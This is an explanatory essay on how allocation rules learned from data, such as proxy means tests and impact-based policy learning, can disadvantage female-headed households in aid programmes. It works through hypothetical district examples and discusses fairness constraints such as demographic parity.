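# Fairness and non-discrimination when learned rules allocate benefits to low-income households

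## How benefits are allocated by rules learned from data

Governments and aid agencies in low- and middle-income countries give cash, food, livestock and training to poor households, but they seldom have enough money to serve every household in need. Many now choose recipients with an allocation rule, a function that takes a household's recorded characteristics, such as its size, housing and assets, and returns a decision on whether to give it a benefit. Analysts learn these rules from data on other households. Researchers who study their fairness ask when such a rule leaves out a disadvantaged group, such as households headed by women, why that can happen even when the rule does not use group membership as an input, and what a programme can do about it.

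*Social Protection in the Developing World* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports that safety net programmes cover about 2.5 billion people and that more than 120 low- and middle-income countries run cash transfers for poor families.

### Why programmes cannot simply check incomes

A benefits office in a rich country can look up what an applicant earns, because employers report wages to the tax authority. Most workers in poorer countries have no employer who reports their wages, or earn too little to appear in the tax records. Banerjee and colleagues explain that governments worry that if they relied on self-reported income, many people who are not poor would understate theirs to claim the benefit.

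Statistical agencies measure living standards by interviewing a sample of households at length about what they consume. These surveys typically reach between 0.001% and 0.01% of a country's population, according to *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), a study of cash transfers in 34 countries. In a country of 50 million, that is 500 to 5,000 people. Interviewing everyone this way would cost too much, and households would have a reason to understate their consumption if benefits depended on their answers.

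Brazil, China and South Africa, all middle-income countries, at first did little to verify declared incomes but later built systems that detect inconsistencies. According to *Methods That Rank People According to Welfare*, part of the World Bank book *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a verified income check is the most accurate method, but it loses precision once more than about 20% of employment is informal. In many of the poorest countries, most employment is informal.

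### The proxy means test

The usual substitute is the proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's living standard from facts an official can easily check. Chile introduced a rudimentary version in 1979. Successors include SISBEN in Colombia, NSER in Pakistan and Listahanan in the Philippines.

A national household survey supplies the formula. It records both consumption and simple characteristics, and its respondents have little reason to lie, because no benefit depends on what they answer. Analysts use it to fit a regression:

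$$y_i = X_i'\beta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the living standard of household $i$, usually its consumption per person, $X_i$ lists its characteristics, $\beta$ holds the weight on each characteristic, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of $y_i$ that the characteristics don't explain. Officials then collect the same characteristics, but not consumption, from every household in the country or from every applicant. They multiply each household's characteristics by the weights, add the results to get a score, and give the benefit to households that score below a cutoff.

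*Illustration of PMT Weights for Selected Variables*, from the same World Bank book, shows part of such a formula. Cooking with gas adds 0.5607 to a household's predicted welfare, piped water inside the dwelling 0.4471, electric or solar lighting 0.1178, and a caretaker with secondary schooling 0.0881. A family that cooks on firewood and draws water from a river gets neither of the first two additions, so it ranks as poorer. The weights become outdated. Ten or fifteen years ago, owning a mobile phone suggested that a person was not poor, but in many countries it no longer does. Georgia therefore updates its formula every four to five years.

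Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017), writing in the magazine *Finance & Development*, list the gender of the household head among the characteristics that a score may include. Applicants usually cannot find out whether it does, because governments tend to keep the weights secret to prevent gaming. That concern has some basis, since Banerjee and colleagues recount that local politicians in Colombia were able to manipulate the data only after the formula became public. But secrecy also leaves a rejected household with no way to check its own score.

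*Patterns in Using and Combining Targeting Methods*, also from the World Bank book, covers 1,985 social assistance and subsidy programmes with a recorded selection method. About 40% of them select household by household. Of those, 62% use a means test, 31% a proxy means test and 22% selection by the community, and some combine methods. Roughly one programme in eight worldwide therefore uses a proxy means test, though this count gives national and tiny schemes equal weight.

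### Exclusion and inclusion errors

A score is a prediction, so some households end up on the wrong side of the cutoff. An exclusion error occurs when a household the programme is meant for does not receive the benefit, and an inclusion error occurs when a household it is not meant for does. The invented numbers below describe a district of 1,000 households, 300 of them poor, with money for 300 benefits.

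| | Receives the benefit | Does not receive it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 180 | 120 (exclusion errors) | 300 |
| Not poor | 120 (inclusion errors) | 580 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The exclusion error rate is 120 out of 300 poor households, or 40%. The inclusion error rate is 120 out of 300 recipients, also 40%. The rates match only because the district has exactly as many benefits as poor households, so each poor household it misses frees a benefit for one that is not poor. If the budget fell to 150 benefits and 105 of them went to poor households, exclusion would rise to 65% and inclusion would drop to 30%, even though the formula would be no better or worse. Some analysts also divide inclusion errors by all households that are not poor (120 out of 700, or 17%), so published rates are comparable only when they use the same denominator.

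Real formulas make large errors. In simulations for Indonesia and Peru that Banerjee and colleagues cite, household characteristics explained between 53% and 66% of the variation in living standards. Yamin (2026), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, quotes average error rates of about 72% for exclusion and 37% for inclusion for a basic proxy means test in nine African countries.

Part of the gap between those two rates may arise because predictions from a regression cluster more tightly around the average than true living standards do, so too few households score below a cutoff set at the poverty line. If living standards follow a bell curve and the formula explains half of their variation, a cutoff set at the living standard below which the poorest fifth fall selects only about 12% of households. A programme can avoid this by serving a fixed number of the lowest scorers, but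 it will still rank many households in the wrong order.

Banerjee and colleagues report that most studies find little or no improvement from replacing the regression with a more flexible machine learning method. Colombia nevertheless now uses machine learning in the fourth version of SISBEN. New sources of data may matter more than new methods. Togo, for example, used mobile phone records to help choose recipients of emergency cash. But Pritadrajati (2026) points out in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* that average accuracy can rise while the same households keep being missed.

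### Predicting who gains

A proxy means test does not measure how much a benefit will help the household that receives it. That information is unnecessary if the aim is to raise spending power this month, because each dollar given raises it by a dollar. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* therefore treats the choice of recipients as a pure prediction problem, with no need to estimate cause and effect. But a goat, a training course or a grant to start a business may double one family's earnings and do nothing for another's.

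The treatment effect is the difference between a household's outcome with the benefit and its outcome without it. In the usual notation, which Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, also adopt, these outcomes are $Y^{(1)}$ and $Y^{(0)}$, and the effect is $Y^{(1)} - Y^{(0)}$. Nobody ever sees both. If a widow receives a grant and earns 40 dollars a month a year later, what she would have earned without it is a matter of inference. Analysts therefore settle for the conditional average treatment effect, which is the average effect among households that share the same recorded characteristics $x$:

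$$\tau(x) = E\left[Y^{(1)} - Y^{(0)} \mid X = x\right]$$

A randomised trial estimates the average effect of a grant by drawing lots to decide who receives it. Apart from the grant, recipients and non-recipients then differ only by chance, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the effect. Comparing past recipients with everyone else is a poor way to estimate it. If officials gave grants to the most enterprising applicants, those applicants would have done better anyway, and the comparison would wrongly attribute that advantage to the grant.

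The same comparison within a subgroup estimates the effect for that subgroup, but subgroups quickly become small. Splitting a trial of 2,000 households by the sex of the household head, three household sizes and four regions leaves 24 cells of about 83 households, only half of which received anything. Much of the difference between cells will be noise. Statistical methods can reduce this problem by pooling information across similar households, but they cannot remove it.

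### The policy learning problem

Policy learning means using data on past outcomes to find the allocation rule with the highest expected value of a stated objective. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, write the problem in a general form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; E\left[u(Y, \pi(X))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[\pi(X)] \le \alpha$$

The rule $\pi$ gives each household a probability of receiving the benefit, $u$ is the value the planner puts on the result, and $\alpha$ is the share of households the budget can cover. The planner has to supply both $u$ and $\alpha$, which cannot be determined from the data. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues add that enlarging an underfunded programme may do far more good than perfecting its allocation rule.

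Suppose the objective is the average outcome, which under a rule $\pi$ equals $E[Y^{(0)}] + E[\pi(X)\,\tau(X)]$. The first term is the average outcome with no programme, which the rule does not affect. The planner maximises the second term by serving households in descending order of treatment effect, $\tau(x)$, until the budget runs out. The best rule is therefore a cutoff on $\tau(x)$ or, if some households cost more to serve, on the gain per unit of cost.

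In *Inferring Welfare Maximizing Treatment Assignment Under Budget Constraints* (2012), Bhattacharya and Dupas developed a method for deciding who should receive a benefit when the budget is limited, and applied it to subsidies for anti-malaria bed nets in western Kenya. They estimated that allocating the subsidies by wealth, the presence of children and possession of a bank account would raise use of the nets by about 9 percentage points over allocation by wealth alone, and by 17 points over random allocation.

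The true $\tau(x)$ is unknown, and much of the theory concerns how badly a rule learned from a finite sample can perform. This theory begins with Charles Manski, who in 2004 framed the choice of a rule as a decision under uncertainty about the process that generated the data. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) calls his formulation foundational. Manski judged rules by their regret, the welfare lost compared with the best possible rule, and looked for the procedure with the smallest worst-case regret.

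Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, proposed a practical method for choosing among a fixed class of rules. It uses a sample to estimate the average welfare each rule would produce, then picks the rule with the highest estimate. They proved that, when the analyst knows each person's chance of treatment, as in a trial, the welfare shortfall from the best rule in the class shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size, and that no method can guarantee a faster rate. Halving the guaranteed shortfall therefore takes about four times as many households. They applied the method to data from a US job training experiment.

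Most programmes have records but no trial. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2017), published in final form in 2021 as *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, extended the guarantees to such records, provided that they contain enough information to identify the benefit's effect. The method uses doubly robust estimates, which combine a model of outcomes with a model of who received the benefit and are correct on average if either model is correct. The planner can also restrict the learning to certain rules, for instance those that fit the budget, take the form of a short decision tree or satisfy a fairness requirement.

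### Need and impact

A need-based rule serves first the households predicted to be poorest without help. An impact-based rule serves first the households predicted to gain most from help. Both have a place in a single formula that Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, use, in which the welfare of household $h$ is

$$W\left(Y_h^0 + T_h\,\Delta_h\right)$$

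For household $h$, $Y_h^0$ is the outcome without help, $\Delta_h$ is the treatment effect, and $T_h$ is 1 if the household receives the benefit and 0 if not. $W$ normally flattens as it rises, so an extra dollar counts for more in a poor household than in a richer one. If every household gained the same amount, the planner could rank them by $Y_h^0$ alone.

When gains differ, the ranking depends on the shape of $W$, and data cannot show which shape is right. Suppose one household lives on 100 dollars a month and would gain 20, while another lives on 200 and would gain 50. With a logarithmic $W$, which values proportional gains, the better-off household comes first because its gain is 25% rather than 20%. With $W(y) = -1/y$, which favours the poor more strongly, the poorer household comes first.

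Need-based rules, which select the most deprived, are the norm in practice, according to Haushofer and colleagues. Sharma and Wilder, who call this approach risk-based targeting, find it in humanitarian aid, services for homeless people and early-warning systems in schools. It requires only data from before the programme began. An impact-based rule requires data on the benefit's effects, preferably from a trial, and few policymakers have such data. Impact-based rules remain mostly a subject of research, in which economists reanalyse completed experiments such as the Kenyan cash transfer programme that Haushofer and colleagues studied.

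### Groups, heads of household and discrimination

Any allocation rule has to distinguish between households. This becomes a matter of discrimination when the distinction follows a sensitive attribute, meaning a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity that should not put people at a disadvantage.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of an attribute such as sex, as a formula would if it deducted points from female applicants. Indirect discrimination means applying the same criterion to everyone when that criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the programme has no good justification for it. For example, a farm grant that requires a registered land title shuts out most women in a district where the registry lists nearly all land under men's names, even though sex is not a criterion. Removing sex from a rule's inputs prevents only direct discrimination.

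A learned rule can assign men and women to different programmes even when the data reflect no hostility towards either. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two courses for unemployed people, where women gain more from vocational training and men gain more from computer classes. A rule that maximises expected employment sends every woman to vocational training and every man to computer classes. Whether that is unfair depends on whether equal access matters in its own right or only the results matter.

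Studies of poor households record the sex of the household head more often than any other attribute, but it is a rough measure. A household is usually a group of people who live together, pool their money and share meals. A female-headed household is one whose recorded head is a woman, but surveys differ on who counts as the head: the main earner, the owner of the house, the person who makes the decisions, or whomever the respondent names. If a husband works in a distant city, one survey will list him as head, while another that counts only residents will list his wife. The share of female-headed households can therefore change from one survey to the next even when the households themselves have not changed.

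The category of female-headed households also combines widows, divorced women, single mothers and the wives of migrants. A migrant's wife may receive money every month, while a widow may have no second earner, so an average over both can misrepresent each of them. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that female-headed households may lack market opportunities that others have, which would reduce their gains from a grant, but this may not be true of every kind of household in the category. The category also excludes most women. Brown and colleagues caution that household data may not accurately reflect the living standards of individual members, so evidence that a rule treats female-headed households fairly does not show that it treats women in male-headed households fairly.

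## How a learned rule comes to disadvantage a group

An allocation rule can pass over female-headed households even if its designers meant no harm. These households may actually gain less from the benefit because of earlier disadvantages. Other variables in the data may stand in for sex. Analysts may have chosen an outcome that measures a household's total gain but not who within it benefits, or surveys may record women's gains less fully than men's, which is a form of label bias. The group may also be so small that analysts estimate its gains badly, or that the majority's gains dominate the average. Several of these six routes can operate in one programme, and whether the result is discrimination depends on which ones do.

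### Lower gains that follow from past disadvantage

A grant produces lasting income only if a household has other resources to combine with it. Suppose a family receives 400 dollars and a dairy cow costs 600. A household that can borrow the other 200 buys the cow and sells the milk. A widow whose husband's brothers took the land when he died may have no security for a loan, so she buys a few hens instead. If she is the only working adult, she has less time to sell the eggs, and if the local cooperative buys only from men, she gets a lower price. A trial would correctly show a smaller treatment effect for households like hers.

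Haushofer and colleagues saw parts of this pattern in Kenya, where every recipient household got about 1,000 dollars regardless of its size. The households that gained most had more working-age adults, and widow-headed households appeared to gain less. The evidence on credit was mixed, since high-gaining households were more likely to have received a loan in the past year but also more likely to have been refused one. This would make sense if cash helps most when a family has a good investment in mind but cannot borrow enough for it. Lack of credit could then raise the gain for a household with a business but lower it for one that needs a loan on top of the grant.

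A hypothetical example shows how a rule treats such differences. A district has 1,000 households and money for 400 transfers, and the programme knows exactly how much each household would gain from one.

| Household | Number | Consumption without help | Gain from a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female-headed, two working adults | 50 | 100 | 60 |
| Female-headed, one working adult | 250 | 100 | 30 |
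| Male-headed, two working adults | 350 | 160 | 60 |
| Male-headed, one working adult | 350 | 160 | 40 |

The impact-based rule gives transfers to the 400 households with two working adults. The need-based rule gives them to all 300 female-headed households, which are the poorest, and assigns the other 100 by lottery among the male-headed households, which are all equally poor. The next table adds a lottery among all 1,000 households for comparison. Its last column shows the difference in average consumption between male-headed and female-headed households after the transfers. Before the transfers, the difference was 60.

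| Rule | Female-headed served | Male-headed served | Total expected gain | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact-based | 17% | 50% | 24,000 | 80 |
| Lottery | 40% | 40% | 18,200 | 66 |
| Need-based | 100% | 14% | 15,500 | 32 |

The need-based rule produces less total gain than the lottery because it sends 250 of its 400 transfers to the households that gain least. The impact-based rule produces the most total gain and widens the gap.

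### Is ranking by gain neutral?

A defender of the impact-based rule can point out that every household with two working adults receives a transfer, whether a woman or a man heads it. Among households with the same gain, the sex of the head doesn't affect who receives a transfer.

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, give this thought a formal version. They use "merit", written $M$, for whatever the decision-maker wants to maximise. A common fairness test, predictive parity, then requires the people selected from each group to have the same average merit:

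$$E[M \mid W = 1, A = a] = E[M \mid W = 1] \quad \text{for every group } a$$

Here $W = 1$ means the person is selected, and $A$ is the group. Kasy and Abebe show that if merit is either yes or no and perfectly predictable, a decision-maker who maximises the objective always passes this test. The example passes too, since the households served gain 60 in both groups. It also passes a second test, balance, which requires people of equal merit to have equal chances of selection.

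The defender can add that switching to the need-based rule also harms some households. An expected 300 male-headed households would lose transfers from which they would have gained 60 each, and the district's total gain would fall by 8,500. The same dispute arises in health care, where a service that maximises healthy years of life gives lower priority to treatments whose patients include many disabled people, since standard measures count a year with a disability as less than a full year. Critics call this double jeopardy, because the disability itself becomes a reason for worse treatment. Nielsen (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination*, finds the objection reasonable but argues that anyone who acts on it must count the benefits that other patients lose.

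Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* that it is not unjust for a group to do worse in relation to one benefit if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. For example, a government might give business grants to the households that can use them and pensions to widows. Haushofer and colleagues suggest a similar division between programmes. The argument is persuasive where the government actually provides the pensions.

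This case shows that the rule does not discriminate directly and that departing from it reduces the total gain. It does not show that the rule is neutral, because gain can be measured in more than one way. The impact-based rule counts a unit of consumption equally whoever receives it. If the planner counts proportional gains instead (a logarithmic $W$, in the notation of the previous section), the same 400 households come first. With the more strongly pro-poor $W(y) = -1/y$, the planner serves all 300 female-headed households and 100 two-adult male-headed ones, for a total gain of 16,500. All three rules rank households by expected gain in welfare, but the third gives 250 of the 400 transfers to different households than the other two.

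Kasy and Abebe present their formal result as a criticism of the fairness tests. Under these tests, any inequality justified by merit counts as fair, wherever the differences in merit came from. The tests measure only treatment inside the programme, so they don't detect the gap between the groups growing from 60 to 80. They also don't measure inequality within each group.

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) explains what might be wrong with a rule even when its predictions are accurate. She distinguishes data that injustice has made inaccurate from data that accurately record the effects of injustice, such as the poor skills of someone the state sent to an underfunded school. An employer who rejects that person for lack of skills did not cause the injustice, but uses its effect as a reason to make her position worse. Hellman calls this compounding injustice and holds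 that it always counts against a decision, although other reasons can outweigh it.

On this view it matters why the widow gains little. If her in-laws seized her land, an agency that turns her down because she has no land compounds an injustice. If she lacks a second earner because her husband died of an illness for which nobody was to blame, that is a misfortune, and Hellman confines her argument to injustice, though she does not rule out extending it. A column headed "working adults" does not show whether injustice or misfortune left a household without a second earner. Hellman argues that decision-makers should act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason to avoid compounding an injustice is weaker the less likely it is that injustice was the cause.

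Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, focuses on future harm. He argues that inequality that follows a visible line such as race or sex does extra damage, partly because it feeds stereotypes that lead people to behave in ways that confirm them. Selecting accurately on merit reproduces the pattern, and would do so even if the decision-maker could see the future. Hellman's principle gives a poor man who lives alone because of an injustice the same kind of claim as the widow, whereas Eidelson's concern applies to him only if his disadvantage is part of a pattern. Eidelson's objection also depends on scale, since 400 grants may have little effect on the position of women in a country.

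Judged by its effects, the impact-based rule in the example is indirect discrimination as the UN's *General comment no. 20, Non-discrimination in economic, social and cultural rights* (2009) uses the term. People who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about whether the extra gain of 8,500 justifies serving 17% of one group and 50% of the other, and therefore about whether the rule is also wrongful.

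### Why deleting the sex column fails

Deleting the sex of the household head from the data changes nothing in the example. The rule still serves every household with two working adults, and 83% of female-headed households have only one, compared with 50% of male-headed ones. Bearth and colleagues call deleting sensitive attributes a naive approach because the disparity persists if the remaining characteristics correlate with the deleted ones.

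The correlation can produce a disparity even if it is too weak to reveal the sex of a household's head. In the example, 350 of the 600 one-adult households have male heads, so an official who guessed sex from the number of adults would often be wrong. The disparity arises because the number of adults affects the gain and the two groups differ in how many adults they have.

Other characteristics matter mainly because they reveal sex. When analysts delete sex, $S$, the predicted gain for a household with characteristics $x$ becomes an average over the heads it might have:

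$$\tau(x) = \sum_s P(S = s \mid X = x)\,\tau(x, s)$$

For one-adult households, the prediction is $\frac{250}{600} \times 30 + \frac{350}{600} \times 40$, or about 36. If the data also record whether the head is a widow, and the survey uses that word only for women, then for households headed by widows the probability that the head is a woman rises to 1 and the prediction falls back to 30, because the model has recovered the deleted attribute.

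Deleting the sex column does change who receives transfers when sex carries information that nothing else in the data supplies. Suppose the district had 700 transfers. After serving the two-adult households, a rule that uses sex would give the other 300 transfers to one-adult male-headed households, which gain 40 each, rather than to female-headed ones, which gain 30. It would then serve 93% of male-headed households and only 17% of female-headed ones. Without the sex column, the one-adult households have identical data, so the rule must draw lots among them, and the shares become 75% and 58%. The deletion lowers total gain by 1,250. It removes direct discrimination and, at this budget, much of the disparity, but an agency would have to run both versions on its own data to know whether deletion would have a similar effect there.

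Here, unlike elsewhere, whether discrimination is direct can depend on the official's intention. An official who adds widowhood to the formula to keep women out is discriminating directly, even if the formula doesn't mention sex. If the official instead uses the number of working adults because a grant needs labour to succeed, the reason is unrelated to sex, but it must still be asked whether that reason justifies the result.

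### What the recorded outcome leaves out

The discussion so far has assumed that the gains are correct. A rule can also disadvantage a group by maximising the wrong quantity, and the most common simplification is to treat the household as one person.

Neither a household's total gain nor its gain per person shows whether the family shares the gain or the husband keeps it all. Haushofer and colleagues set inequality inside households aside because their data did not let them examine it. Their results do show that dividing by household size makes a large difference. On an index of food security that behaves like a measure per person, the most deprived half of households gained as much as the half that the model had picked for the largest gains. On total food consumption, the half picked by the model gained about twice as much as the most deprived half. If a family of six gains 60 and a widow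 with one child gains 30, the family ranks first by total gain, but the widow's household ranks first per person, with 15 each compared with 10. The total is the better measure if every person counts equally and families share, because the gain per person ignores how many people receive it.

Measuring only the recipient's own gain can also mislead. Several trials had found that business grants and loans raised men's profits but not women's. In *Household Matters*, Bernhardt, Field and colleagues (2019) re-examined experiments in three countries. A summary of the paper by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, lists 793 entrepreneurs in Ghana, 408 in Sri Lanka and 169 loan groups in India. The women had typically put the money into their husbands' businesses. At the household level, Bernhardt and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that grants to women and to men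 raised income equally. Where a woman ran the household's only business, they found large increases in profits.

A rule trained on the profits of each recipient's own business would therefore rate women as poor prospects, including those who run their family's only business and would gain a great deal. Training on household income would remove that error, but the rule would then not account for whether a woman controls the money the programme gave her. Comparing female-headed with male-headed households would not reveal this, because the women concerned live in male-headed households.

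Label bias arises when the recorded outcome is systematically wrong for one group. Suppose a grant raises a widow's true consumption by 60, of which 40 is food she grows and eats at home, and interviewers record only half of home-grown food. Her recorded gain is then 40, so a rule that requires a gain of at least 50 excludes her. Whether an error helps or harms a group depends on the kind of rule. If interviewers instead miss 20 units of her consumption both with and without the grant, the error cancels in the treatment effect, but she still looks poorer than she is, so a need-based rule would favour her.

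Eidelson mentions a related case from American health care, in which a hospital directs extra care to the patients with the highest predicted costs. White patients tend to use more health care than equally sick Black patients, so they rank higher on predicted cost. Label bias is the easiest of the six routes to condemn, because nobody can defend the disparity as necessary for a larger total gain. A rule that ranks the widow by 40 when she gains 60 fails even at its own aim of increasing the total gain.

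### Small groups and large majorities

Real programmes have to estimate how much people would gain from help, and their estimates are least accurate where they have the least data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the effect of help is much harder to estimate than the outcome without it, and Sharma and Wilder conclude that real datasets can be too small to show who benefits most.

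Suppose the district runs a trial with 2,000 households in the same proportions as before and gives half of them the grant. Only 100 of the 2,000 are female-headed with two working adults, while 700 are male-headed with two. If consumption within each kind of household has a standard deviation of 100, the estimated gain has a standard error of about 20 in the smaller group and 8 in the larger one. The true gain is 60 in both, but the estimate for the smaller group could easily be 40 or 80.

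Analysts usually use regularisation, a penalty on complexity that keeps a model from fitting noise. The penalty pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, which improves predictions overall but can erase what is distinctive about a small group. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model trained on a proper randomised experiment can still predict the wrong average effect for a group, though the paper's applications come from digital platforms rather than aid. Adding a column for group membership does not reliably help, since regularisation can drop it. Fitting a separate model for each group leaves the smaller group's model with even less data.

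How noisy estimates affect a group depends on how analysts handle the noise. Suppose true gains have the same average, 50, and the same standard deviation, 10, in two groups, and the programme serves anyone above 60. With perfect information, 16% of each group qualifies. If the estimates for the smaller group have an error with a standard deviation of 10, they vary more than the true gains, and 24% of that group qualifies. If analysts shrink those estimates towards the average in the statistically optimal way, the estimates vary less than the true gains, and only 8% qualifies. *Signed Exposure* (2026), a study of how algorithms distribute attention, proves a general version for a fixed number of places, in which raw noise raises the noisier group's share and shrinkage lowers it. The extra places that come from raw noise are of limited value because many go to the wrong members of the group.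 Rescaling the scores cannot recover the selection that accurate estimates would have produced.

This disparity, too, is hard to justify on grounds of efficiency, because more data on the small group would both reduce it and improve the rule. An agency has a weaker defence if it could have interviewed more female-headed households.

Being a minority can hurt a group even when every estimate is exact. Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, write average welfare as

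$$p_1 W_1(\pi) + (1 - p_1)\,W_0(\pi)$$

where $W_1$ and $W_0$ are the average gains of the disadvantaged group and of everyone else under the rule $\pi$, and $p_1$ is the disadvantaged group's share of the population. A small group therefore carries a small weight. If the rule can use every relevant characteristic, this does no harm, because it ranks each household by its own gain. The weight matters when one simple rule has to fit everyone.

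Suppose 700 of the 1,000 households are male-headed and 300 are female-headed, and half of each group owns land. A programme can serve only 500 households and must choose them by land ownership alone. In male-headed households, owners gain 60 and the landless gain 40, while in female-headed households, owners gain 30 and the landless gain 60. Across both groups, owners gain 51 on average and the landless gain 46, so a rule that maximises the average gain selects owners. If the two groups were equal in size, the averages would be 45 for owners and 50 for the landless, and the same method would select the landless.

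Both groups have a 50% chance of a transfer, so a check on access would show no disparity, but the transfers to female-headed households go to those that benefit least from them. A rule that could also use sex would serve male-headed owners and female-headed landless households, and all 500 would gain 60. The ban on using sex is meant to protect women, but in this case it contributes to their disadvantage.

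### Tight budgets and accurate scores

All of these routes create or exaggerate a difference in scores between groups. How much that difference matters depends on the budget and on the accuracy of the ranking, as Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, showed in August 2026. They give each person a true score $Z$, which follows a bell curve within each of two groups. The averages of the groups differ by $\Delta$. The programme sees only an imperfect version,

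$$Y = \rho Z + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\rho$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect accuracy). It serves everyone whose $Y$ exceeds a cutoff $t$. Let $D$ be the higher-scoring group's chance of selection divided by the other group's. As places become scarce and $t$ rises, $\ln D$ approaches $t\rho\Delta$ plus a term that stays bounded. Scarcity and accuracy therefore multiply each other's effect. The reason is that noise sometimes lifts members of the lower-scoring group over the cutoff, and an accurate ranking takes those chances away.

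Their simulation used 20,000 people in two equal groups with a gap of half a standard deviation. The formula gives these chances of selection for the two groups:

| Accuracy | 40% of people served | 5% of people served |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho = 1$ | 50% and 30% (ratio 1.6) | 7.4% and 2.6% (ratio 2.8) |
| $\rho = 0.5$ | 45% and 35% (ratio 1.3) | 6.3% and 3.7% (ratio 1.7) |

The ratio grows exponentially with the cutoff, as Moon and colleagues say, but the cutoff rises slowly as the budget shrinks. Cutting the places from 5% to 1% raises the ratio from 2.8 to about 3.9. The difference in percentage points falls as places become scarce, from 19 points to 5 in the first row. The researchers defend the ratio by arguing that everyone's chances are small under rationing, so differences will look small however the system distributes places.

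The researchers also tested the idea on two sets of real records. One covered 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency. A language model read 37,201 case notes, and the researchers scored each family by how often the notes showed no progress towards its goals. The other covered about 135,000 American breast cancer patients, scored by their predicted risk of death. When 5% of people were selected, the chance of selection was 9.1% for families in inner Toronto and 3.2% for those further out, and 8.8% for Black patients and 4.5% for white patients. In both datasets, the ratio between the two groups' chances rose as the share of people selected fell, although the Toronto figures fluctuate, as expected when 5% is about 29 families. The researchers varied accuracy by adding noise to the existing scores, so they did not compare real systems of different quality. Neither dataset concerns cash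 or aid, and the theory assumes two groups with equal spread and equally accurate scores.

In both datasets the ranking favours the group at higher risk, so a more accurate score directs more help to people who seem to need it more. Moon and colleagues accept that the arithmetic is the same whether the disparity is good or bad. For poor households, its effect depends on whether the rule ranks them by need or by impact. A tighter budget and a better formula raise the relative chances of female-headed households under a need-based rule if those households are poorer, but lower them under an impact-based rule if they also gain less from the benefit.

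The effect also requires scores that differ from household to household. If the budget in the district of 1,000 were cut from 400 transfers to 100, 400 households would be tied at a gain of 60 under the impact-based rule. Recipients would have to be chosen from them by lot, and male-headed households would remain exactly three times as likely to be served as female-headed ones.

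## Fairness constraints that can be imposed on a learned rule

Programme administrators who object to the result of plain policy learning can change the problem it solves. They can require equal chances of receiving a benefit across groups, require equal gains, or give more weight to gains for poorer households. These options lead to different recipients and cannot always be combined.

The hypothetical district of 1,000 households, which can fund 400 transfers, illustrates the differences. Its impact-based rule gives transfers to 50 of 300 female-headed households and 350 of 700 male-headed ones, for a total gain of 24,000. In the formulas below, $S$ is 1 for a female-headed household and 0 for a male-headed one, $\pi(x,s)$ is the chance that a household with characteristics $x$ in group $s$ receives a transfer, and $\tau(x,s)$ is its expected gain from a transfer.

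### Equal chances of a transfer

Action fairness requires the rule to serve the same share of each group:

$$E[\pi(X,S) \mid S=1] = E[\pi(X,S) \mid S=0]$$

Computer scientists call this demographic parity or statistical parity. Zhou (2023) proved in *Mind the Gap* that the best rule of this kind ranks households by expected gain within each group and serves the same top share of each. In the district, the top 40% of female-headed households are the 50 with two working adults and 70 of those with one. The top 40% of male-headed households are 280 with two working adults. The total gain is 21,900, which is 2,100 less than under the impact-based rule, because 70 transfers move from households that gain 60 to households that gain 30.

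Analysts can reach such a rule by adding the requirement to the optimisation or by transforming the data beforehand. Bearth and colleagues transform the data. They replace each characteristic $A$ with

$$\tilde{A} = F_A^{-1}\big(F_{A \mid S}(A, S)\big)$$

Here $F_{A \mid S}$ gives a household's rank within its own group, from 0 to 1, and $F_A^{-1}$ turns that rank into the value with the same rank among all households. The method therefore treats a female-headed household with more land than 70% of female-headed households as if it had more land than 70% of all households. When households tie, as they do on the number of working adults, the method ranks the tied households at random. In the district, it produces exactly the rule above. All female-headed households with two working adults receive a transfer, as do 28% of those with one and 80% of male-headed households with two.

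Bearth and colleagues then learn a policy tree, a short sequence of threshold questions that ends in a decision. Because thresholds on a transformed scale are hard to interpret, they convert them back to the original units, which yields a separate tree for each group. Officials can then read the rule and see that it sets different conditions for women and men.

The method guarantees equal chances only if the transformed characteristics are jointly independent of the group. In practice, Bearth and colleagues adjust one characteristic at a time. Suppose half the households in each group own land, and half own livestock. Among male-headed households, the same half owns both, while no female-headed household owns both. Each characteristic is equally common in both groups, but a tree that requires both selects half of the male-headed households and none of the female-headed ones. Adjusting the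 characteristics jointly would require estimating the distribution of each one given all the others, separately for each group, which is hard. Bearth and colleagues therefore advise testing whether the final decisions are independent of the group.

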